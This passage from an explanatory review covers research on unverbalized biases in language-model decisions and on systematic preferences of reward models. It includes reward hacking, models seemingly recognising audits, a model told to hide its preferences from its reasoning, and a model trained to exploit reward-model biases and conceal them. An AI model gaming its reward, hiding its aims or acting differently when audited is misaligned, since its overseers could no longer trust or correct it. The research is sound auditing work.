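Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues instead asks a language model what to test. It looks for unverbalized biases, which meet two conditions. Changing the attribute has to shift the decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain. And among the applications where the decision flips, the reasoning may cite the attribute as a justification in at most 30% of cases. The pipeline has six steps:

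1. Sort the applications into ten groups by similarity and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model, which proposes concepts that might sway a biased person, such as religion or tone. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions.
3. Have a second language model write two versions of each application, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it. A third checks up to 100 pairs per concept for other changes, and the concept stays only if at least 75% of them pass.
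4. Collect the tested model's reasoning on the original applications, and drop every concept that it cites in more than 30% of them.
5. Give the tested model both versions, starting with 200 applications. Drop the concept if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips.
6. Test whether the flips favour one version. Stop if the answer is already clear, and otherwise add more applications and repeat.

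The last step uses McNemar's test. Let b be the number of applications that the model approves only with the concept, and c the number that it approves only without it. The statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Applications that get the same decision in both versions don't count toward the statistic. If the concept had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

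Testing many concepts at the 5% level would still produce false alarms, so the pipeline applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of concepts tested. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications, 84 concepts remained after step 4, so the threshold is about 0.0006. The correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in UNMASK because it limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5%.

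Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities, so the threshold is stricter at first:

$$\alpha_s=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

Here t_s is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that corresponds to the final threshold. With 84 concepts, the p-value must be below about 0.000001 halfway through, but only below 0.0006 at the end. The pipeline also stops testing a concept once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for seven models and three tasks.

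### How a preference hides among individual decisions

Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point preference for applicants with a minority religion, mentioned earlier, came from the pipeline's loan task. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

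Arcuschin and colleagues don't give the number of flips behind the net difference of about 93 decisions in 2,500 applications, but one can estimate it by arithmetic. Their p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a statistic of about 24.1, so

$$b+c=\frac{(b-c)^2}{\chi^2}\approx\frac{92.5^2}{24.1}\approx 355$$

About 224 decisions flipped in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it, a difference of 93. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, we would expect about 178 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 224 is far outside the range of chance.

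Someone inspecting single decisions would probably miss this. About 86% of the applicants got the same answer in both versions, so a random sample of ten has about a 22% chance of containing no flips. And 37% of the flips favored the majority religion, so an inspector who found one flip would have a good chance of concluding that the model preferred that religion.

Even a correct guess based on one flip would have little evidence behind it. The researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to each response and collected only one response per version, so some decisions would have flipped without any change to the application. These flips tend to cancel out in a large sample, but nobody can recognise them individually.

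The test may have used fewer than 2,500 pairs. The paper's results table marks it as stopped early, and the published confidence interval is wider than 2,500 pairs could produce. Another of Claude's loan tests stopped after 1,490 applications. If this one also stopped there, the same arithmetic gives about 126 flips, with roughly 91 in one direction and 35 in the other. More than nine in ten applicants would then have received the same answer both times.

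### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The hiring task used 1,336 inputs based on Karvonen and Marks's résumé dataset, and the other tasks used synthetic loan and university applications. The table counts each concept once per model.

| Task | Concepts × models | Dropped: cited in ordinary reasoning | Dropped: cited when the decision flipped | Not significant | Reported as hidden |
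|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 630 | 103 | 324 | 180 | 23 |
| Loans | 1,064 | 504 | 400 | 142 | 18 |
| Admissions | 553 | 446 | 59 | 37 | 11 |
| All | 2,247 | 1,053 | 783 | 359 | 52 |

The pipeline dropped 1,836 of the 2,247 candidates, or 82%, because the models cited them in their reasoning. The paper's results tables describe these concepts as significant. But the paper also says the pipeline filters out cited concepts before the significance test, so many of the dropped concepts may have had no effect on decisions.

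Some preferences stated openly in the reasoning had much larger effects than the hidden ones. For example, an address in the right city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and a statement about taking online courses raised it by 18. The 52 hidden effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.4.

Of the 52 preferences, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favour women or minorities. The hiring results agree with those of Karvonen and Marks, who chose the attributes themselves. The 52 include repeats, because the pipeline often tested the same preference in several ways. For example, Claude's preference for women in hiring appears four times, from different edits that signal gender.

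The other six findings are new. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4.0 points, though the job didn't require Spanish. Both Gemma models and Gemini approved more loans for applicants with good English, and the Gemma models also favoured a formal tone.

The researchers also tested French, German and Mandarin to find out whether Spanish mattered as a language skill. They used four other models and 200 résumés for each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but none of these effects passed the full test.

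Whether a preference is hidden can depend on the task and the model. In hiring, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, but it was cited in the reasoning 79% of the time, so the preference wasn't hidden in that task. For one concept about race in university admissions, race came up in Grok's reasoning in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The pipeline found no hidden preferences in Grok's admissions decisions, mainly because Grok mentions so much in its reasoning.

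Training a model specifically to reason did not seem to make it more open about its reasons. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, which had this training, with a model built from the same base without it. Each had three hidden preferences in the loan task, and the share of concepts that the pipeline dropped because the model cited them was almost identical.

### How far to trust the findings

An edit can change more than the concept it targets, as in the tests of text classifiers. The third model's check removed 42% of all concepts for this reason, and 65% of the hiring concepts. For instance, it rejected the edits for résumé length because the shorter résumés had also lost accomplishments.

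Some of the surviving edits have the same problem. In one published pair on tone, the casual applicant wants money to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a much-needed vacation with family. A loan officer might care about that difference regardless of tone. The edits for Spanish sometimes added experience as a translator. A concept can pass when a quarter of its pairs are faulty. If those pairs each raised approvals by 12 points, they alone could produce an effect of 3 points.

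This objection is weaker for gender and race, where many edits change only a name or pronoun. But the measured preference still depends on how the edits are written. Arcuschin and colleagues had one set of gender edits written three times, and Gemma 3 12B's preference for women measured 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

The 30% threshold is arbitrary, and the pipeline can label a preference unverbalized even when almost a third of the relevant responses cite it. The exact value makes little difference in practice, because only 8% of the concepts that reached the check on flipped decisions had a rate between 20% and 40%. More than half had a rate above 50%.

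A bigger problem is that the paper counts a concept as cited even when the model's reasoning dismisses it, for example by calling race "not a factor". A model could therefore favour one race, write each time that race is irrelevant, and never appear on the list. Grok's reasoning on loans sometimes contained such disclaimers. Anyone auditing a model for unfairness would also need to examine the dropped concepts.

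Language models also do most of the judging. The model that checks the reasoning agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 84% of 100 samples. Its errors were mostly cautious, so it probably removed some hidden preferences that it should have kept. The model that checks the edits rated 80% of 75 pairs within one point of a person's rating on a five-point scale. All the human annotators were among the paper's authors. The method tests only the attributes that a language model proposes, so it can miss others.

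As a more direct check, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour one kind of applicant without revealing this in its reasoning. The pipeline found 34 of 40 such preferences. It also correctly dropped all 40 preferences that the model was told to state openly. However, for the secret preferences, the researchers told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, and such a strong rule is much easier to find than a preference of 3 points.

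The published confidence intervals are too wide because they come from a formula for two unrelated groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. As a result, only 35 of the 52 reported effects (67%) have a 95% interval that excludes zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test. For the preference about religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while one based on the estimated flips would run from about 2.2 to 5.2.

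The published effect sizes are more doubtful. Arcuschin and colleagues used strict tests, and an effect is more likely to pass a strict test when chance has made it look larger, so the sizes may well be too high. They call the sizes lower bounds because the tests discard borderline cases, but that means only that the list of effects is probably incomplete.

### Newer models and conflicting audits

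The models in the two studies above date from 2025 or earlier. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of made-up candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or white. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a net difference of 510 decisions, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction.

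None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these gaps remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Most later models also favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in how developers train them to behave. The later models fit the earlier findings, but the evidence for a reversal comes from a single old model and conflicts with another result for GPT-3.5-turbo. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested that model on loan applications, it favoured Black over white applicants by 5.0 points and women over men by 3.3. The two tests used different tasks, only one had the model write out its reasoning, and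 the loan test stated race explicitly. The direction of a preference may therefore depend on the situation as much as on the model's age.

GPT-5.4-mini's good result may also not hold in more realistic prompts. The prompts contained little about the employer, and Karvonen and Marks found that models that appear fair in simple prompts can show large gaps in realistic ones. Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers and turned off the reasoning of newer models, so their results can't show whether those models would mention race or gender.

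Other audits have produced conflicting evidence on whether models have a preference at all. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews several that found racial and gender disparities, including a large experiment in which models gave lower scores to names associated with Black men. It also describes a study of Indian interview transcripts in which changing names associated with gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

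The strongest evidence against a general preference comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and fixed their main test before collecting data. Earlier research had found that the same models could seem to favour a group when rating applicants and disfavour it when ranking them. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The advantage in ratings was in the same direction as in the earlier research but about half as large.

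The order of the applicants mattered as much as any measured demographic effect, because models tended to prefer whoever came first. *Beyond the Name* (2026) shows how this can create an apparent bias. When models had to choose between two résumés, they overwhelmingly picked the first, and in one comparison they appeared to select some ethnic groups only 39% as often as others. When models could declare a tie, seven of nine did so in at least 94% of cases, and the apparent bias disappeared.

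The order of applications can't explain the gaps in the studies by Karvonen and Marks, Arcuschin and colleagues, or Gao and colleagues, because the models in those studies judged one application at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models almost always recognise an audit when its purpose is obvious. If models show less racial and gender bias when they recognise an audit, simple audits may underestimate the preferences that affect real applicants.

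## Systematic preferences of reward models

A language model gets many of its habits from a reward model, which scores its answers during training. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A shortcut in a reward model can do more damage than one in an X-ray classifier, because the language model can raise its score by adding the cue to any answer, which researchers call reward hacking. The classifier's shortcut causes errors only on images that contain the cue.

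### How a slight preference for length grows

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training objective for a reward model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the answer that people preferred and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

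Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so training encourages the reward model to use any feature that tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Suppose that in every pair the two answers are equally good, one is 100 words longer, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The average loss is smallest when the extra 100 words add w points to the score, where σ(w) = 0.6, so w = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

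That preference is slight, but it can outweigh a real difference in quality:

| Answer | Points for quality | Words | Points for length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1.0 | 50 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Partly wrong and long | 0.2 | 350 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The long answer wins by 0.4 points. Without the points for length, the correct answer would have won by 0.8.

Optimisation makes a reward model's length bias matter more. If a developer generates 100 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will always be the longest, however few points each word adds. Training the language model on the scores has a similar effect, because the model can keep raising its score by writing more.

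Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to score higher on a public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, and another language model's rating of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The quality rating hardly changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. When they trained a second language model, its answers grew only from 301 to 318 words and quality improved slightly more, so the size of the effect depends on the model being trained.

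### Patterns in the preference data

One can look for such preferences before training a reward model by searching the data for patterns that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models. They ran the first stages of UNMASK, their pipeline for finding surface patterns in text, on each of the collection's six subsets separately.

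The strongest pattern was in the safety subset, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the Focus subset, nine of the top ten patterns concerned length, formatting or other structural features of an answer. Patterns in other subsets included headings in answers to factual questions and a teacher-like opening in answers to mathematical ones. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The subset may have no surface cues, or the pipeline's one-line rules may just be unable to express them.

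The odds ratio of 161 is less precise than it looks. To two decimal places, the fraction of answers with an apologetic refusal that were on one side of the comparison, presumably the preferred side, was 1.00. When a pattern never occurs on the other side, the odds ratio is infinite without a correction. Suppose 40 of 100 preferred answers contain a refusal and none of 100 rejected answers do. A common correction adds one half to each of the four counts and gives an odds ratio of about 135. If one rejected answer also contained a refusal, the same calculation would give about 44.

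It is also doubtful that the pattern is spurious, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, just as an insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic. The apology may be irrelevant, but it can't be distinguished from the refusal in data where the two occur together.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that the pipeline recovers known biases of reward models. This claim is too strong, because they did not test any reward model on these patterns. The missing test matters for the Focus subset, where long and heavily formatted answers were mostly rejected, so a reward model that favours length would lose points.

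### Adding and removing one habit at a time

RewardExplainer tests the reward model itself, and it does not need a list of suspected cues. He and colleagues trained a language model to look at two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and to propose short explanations such as "restates the original equation before solving it". They call these mechanisms. The method has four steps:

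1. Propose several mechanisms for each pair of answers.
2. Have another language model add the mechanism to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. Score both edited answers. The mechanism passes if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
4. Train the explainer to prefer mechanisms that passed to those that did not.

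One of their examples shows how strong such preferences can be. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer works through numbered steps and concludes that v = 24. The other says only that v = 4, with 95% confidence. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3.

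On 300 new pairs, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainer's mechanisms passed the test in both directions, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. GPT-4o, which had no such training, reached 35% to 38%. The training helps, but most mechanisms still fail. The test is also lenient because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the mechanisms would pass in both directions.

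To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with people about which answer was better. GPT-5.5 then combined the remaining mechanisms into six:

- padding an answer without adding content
- formal or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding uses or topics that the user did not ask about
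- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

All six come from mechanisms that passed in the pair where the explainer proposed them, but the published success rates do not measure how well the six hold as general rules. The six also rest on little data. If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, the whole list would come from about a dozen disagreements.

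Some preferences may hold only in certain contexts. In a separate analysis of 100 pairs, the same reward model seemed to favour both plain answers that avoid digression and answers that expand beyond the question. Opposing preferences like these could cancel out in an average over all prompts, as attribution scores can when a cue helps one type of applicant and harms another.

### Training against the six mechanisms

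If the list describes real preferences, training a reward model to resist them should make it harder to mislead. He and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and rewrote each rejected answer to include one of the listed mechanisms, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. A language model checked that the preferred answer was still better. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model not to favor a worse answer because it contains the added mechanism.

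They repeated the discovery step for two other reward models and mixed the new pairs with an equal amount of ordinary data. For comparison, they trained each reward model on ordinary data alone, in the same total amount as the mixture. Each table cell gives the accuracy in percent before training, after training on ordinary data, and after training on the mixture. The first two tests measure resistance to superficial cues and the third measures general ability.

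| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three reward models. The JudgeBiasBench results are better evidence for the discovered mechanisms. On that benchmark, FsfairX and RM-Mistral improved by 4 to 5 points more with the targeted pairs than with ordinary data, but Skywork gained almost nothing from the targeted pairs. General ability changed by less than 2 points in every case.

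These results suggest that the mechanisms are useful as a group. They can't show which of the six mattered, because each reward model trained on all of its mechanisms together.

### When a longer answer is better

A preference for length is not spurious if the extra words help answer the question. Longer answers often contain more facts, examples and warnings, so a good reward model's scores should rise with length to some extent. Showing that a model uses length as a shortcut requires changing the length while holding quality constant, which is harder than removing a copyright tag from a photograph to test an image classifier.

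An edit published by He and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The original answer to a question about why cattle can fly was confusing: cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. To test a preference for direct answers, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new sentence also corrected the answer. The opposite edit is more informative. It moved the statement that cattle cannot fly from the beginning of a correct answer towards the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

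The same problem affects the list of six mechanisms. The example for uncertainty involves a model with an expected accuracy of 70%, which varies by about 2 points between runs. Adding an unsupported claim of "80–90% confidence" makes the answer worse, but mentioning the 2-point variation would improve it. A reward model that favours statements of uncertainty would correctly score that version higher.

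Counting only cases where the reward model disagrees with people is a sensible safeguard, because it excludes cases where both preferred the longer answer. But people also disagree with each other and make mistakes, so the reward model may sometimes be right when it disagrees with them.

Language models did much of the quality checking in these experiments, which is convenient when there are thousands of answers. But language models that judge answers can have the same weaknesses as reward models, which is why JudgeBiasBench exists. If a judge also favours formal wording, it may rate a more formal rewrite as a better answer, and the researchers would then dismiss a real bias as a difference in quality.

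Another approach is to use questions with known right and wrong answers and vary the style of the answers independently of correctness. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, does this at three levels. The correct answer has more formatting than the wrong one in easy pairs, the same formatting in normal pairs, and less in hard pairs. A reward model that ignored formatting would do about equally well at all three levels.

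### Switching off the response to formatting

Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) used RM-Bench to test a correction made inside the reward model. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, and a plain copy of each. They ran the reward model on both versions and compared its sparse-autoencoder features.

For each feature, the method calculates the average difference in activation between the formatted and plain versions. It divides this by a measure of how much the difference varies, so that features with a strong and consistent response to formatting score highest. It then sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model processes an answer, which requires no further training.

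Most of the best candidates were in the network's second to fourth layers and responded to visible markup. One was active on the asterisks that mark bold text. This location is plausible because early layers deal mostly with a text's surface features.

The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over six reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B.

| RM-Bench pairs | Before | Features switched off |
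|---|---|---|
| Easy (correct answer has more formatting) | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| Normal (same formatting) | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Hard (wrong answer has more formatting) | 46.2 | 53.5 |
| All | 69.5 | 69.9 |

The lower score on easy pairs is partly a good sign, because formatting had been raising the reward models' accuracy there. The normal pairs are the best check on general quality. Accuracy on them fell for all six reward models, but by only about 1 point on average.

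However, much of the preference remained. The correction reduced the gap between easy and hard pairs by less than a third, from about 42 points to about 30. Sun and colleagues write that suppressing the features eliminates format-based differences, but their results contradict this.

They also argue that sparse autoencoders are necessary, because a simpler correction did great damage. It subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations at each layer. For one reward model, this raised accuracy on hard pairs to 81.5% but lowered accuracy on easy pairs to 20.8%. The model had evidently come to prefer plain answers, so the correction was far too strong. Each layer passes its activations on to the next, so subtracting the full difference at every layer may have removed much of it several times. A weaker version might have worked better, so the comparison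 doesn't settle whether the autoencoders are needed.

Features found in one reward model can be risky to use in another. When the researchers switched off the ten features from a Skywork reward model in the Tulu reward model, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but it fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones. Formatting can't help or hurt on normal pairs, so Tulu had apparently used the same features for something besides formatting.

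The method can also address other cues if someone can write suitable pairs. Adding polite phrases to rejected answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. In both cases, the researchers had to name the cue first.

### Editing the final weights

BiasReducer changes only the last step, in which the reward model multiplies its final activations h by a list of weights w to get a score. It covers seven attributes that Liu and colleagues chose in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user).

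They first trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder and gave each attribute its own entry. Measurements such as word counts, along with rewritten answers, taught each entry to follow its attribute. For each attribute, they then calculated a direction C, which describes how the activations change across ordinary answers as the entry for that attribute rises. The edited weights are

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

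where λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that w is (1, 2) and that making an answer longer adds C = (1, 1) to its activations. The longer answer gains 1 + 2 = 3 points. With λ = 1, the new weights are (1, 2) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5), and the longer answer gains −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 points. A λ above 1 would go further and penalise length.

For each new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they correlate with the scores and how much their edits would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits. It doesn't need data on which answers people preferred.

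The table gives the average accuracy in percent for five reward models. It includes the stronger of two comparison methods, which further trained each reward model on additional pairs.

| Test | Before | Further training | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench, superficial cues | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

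The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret. This benchmark contains only pairs in which people chose the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 30% longer, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The hard pairs of RM-Bench have a similar weakness, because a model that always chose the plainer answer would get them right, though it would fail on the easy pairs. An improvement on such tests could therefore come from replacing a bias toward longer or more formatted answers with the opposite bias.

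RM-Mistral-7B shows some sign of this. When Liu and colleagues applied a single edit with λ = 1, which removes the linear link between the attribute and the score, accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose by 21.5 points. With the strength their method chose, it rose by 31.4 points. That strength was probably above 1, in which case part of the extra gain came from penalising the attribute.

To limit damage to general quality, the method rejects any combination of edits that lowers accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 points. When Qwen3-4B trained on scores from the edited version of RM-Mistral-7B rather than the original, its answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rating was 4.53 instead of 4.29. The other language model's answers became shorter than before training, and their quality was practically the same with either version of the reward model. All quality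 ratings come from a single language model, Claude Sonnet 5.

The choice of direction mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues instead used the direction their network uses to reconstruct each attribute, the average gains fell to about half a point on each test. The direction C resembles the pattern-CAV for skin lesions and shares its weakness. If longer answers in the data are usually better, C will include some information about quality, and the edit will remove part of that information.

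The attribute names are also only approximate. On new data, the correlation between an entry and its intended attribute averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching entries of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. An edit labelled "confidence" may therefore also change the response to other things.

### A blind audit of a model that exploits its reward model

An auditor may have to start from the finished language model, without knowing which preferences its reward model had. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, created a model whose behaviour had a known cause, to test whether investigators could find it. They invented 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on made-up documents that described them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and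 to conceal this.

The model also exploited the remaining five biases, which it had encountered only in the documents. This is good evidence that it had learned a general strategy of doing whatever reward models supposedly favour, since learning 47 separate habits would not have led it to exploit the other five.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the strategy. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not discover the strategy.

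The successful teams combined several kinds of evidence. Behavioural tests revealed odd habits, such as writing strange recipes, but didn't by themselves explain why the model had them. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the biases of reward models, which suggested what to look for. The teams then searched the training data and found the documents that described the biases.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but it can't show which kind of access matters most, because three teams had both the weights and the data and only one team had neither. Searching the data was also easier than it would usually be, because ordinary preference data don't contain documents that explain a reward model's biases. In ordinary data, a preference for length appears only as a pattern across thousands of pairs.

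Behavioural tests can still be useful despite the fourth team's failure. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the answer got the model to reveal information about the biases by having it write the user's side of a conversation. Its training had taught it to conceal the biases mainly when answering as an assistant.

The original model was not public, so outside researchers could not repeat the audit. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone with enough computing power can now examine and change its activations, and compare auditing methods on a model whose hidden strategy is known. A useful experiment would give some teams only the weights and others only the training data, to measure how much each kind of access helps. Because the answer is now public, the teams would have to be unfamiliar with the original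 study, or the researchers would have to train a new version with different biases.
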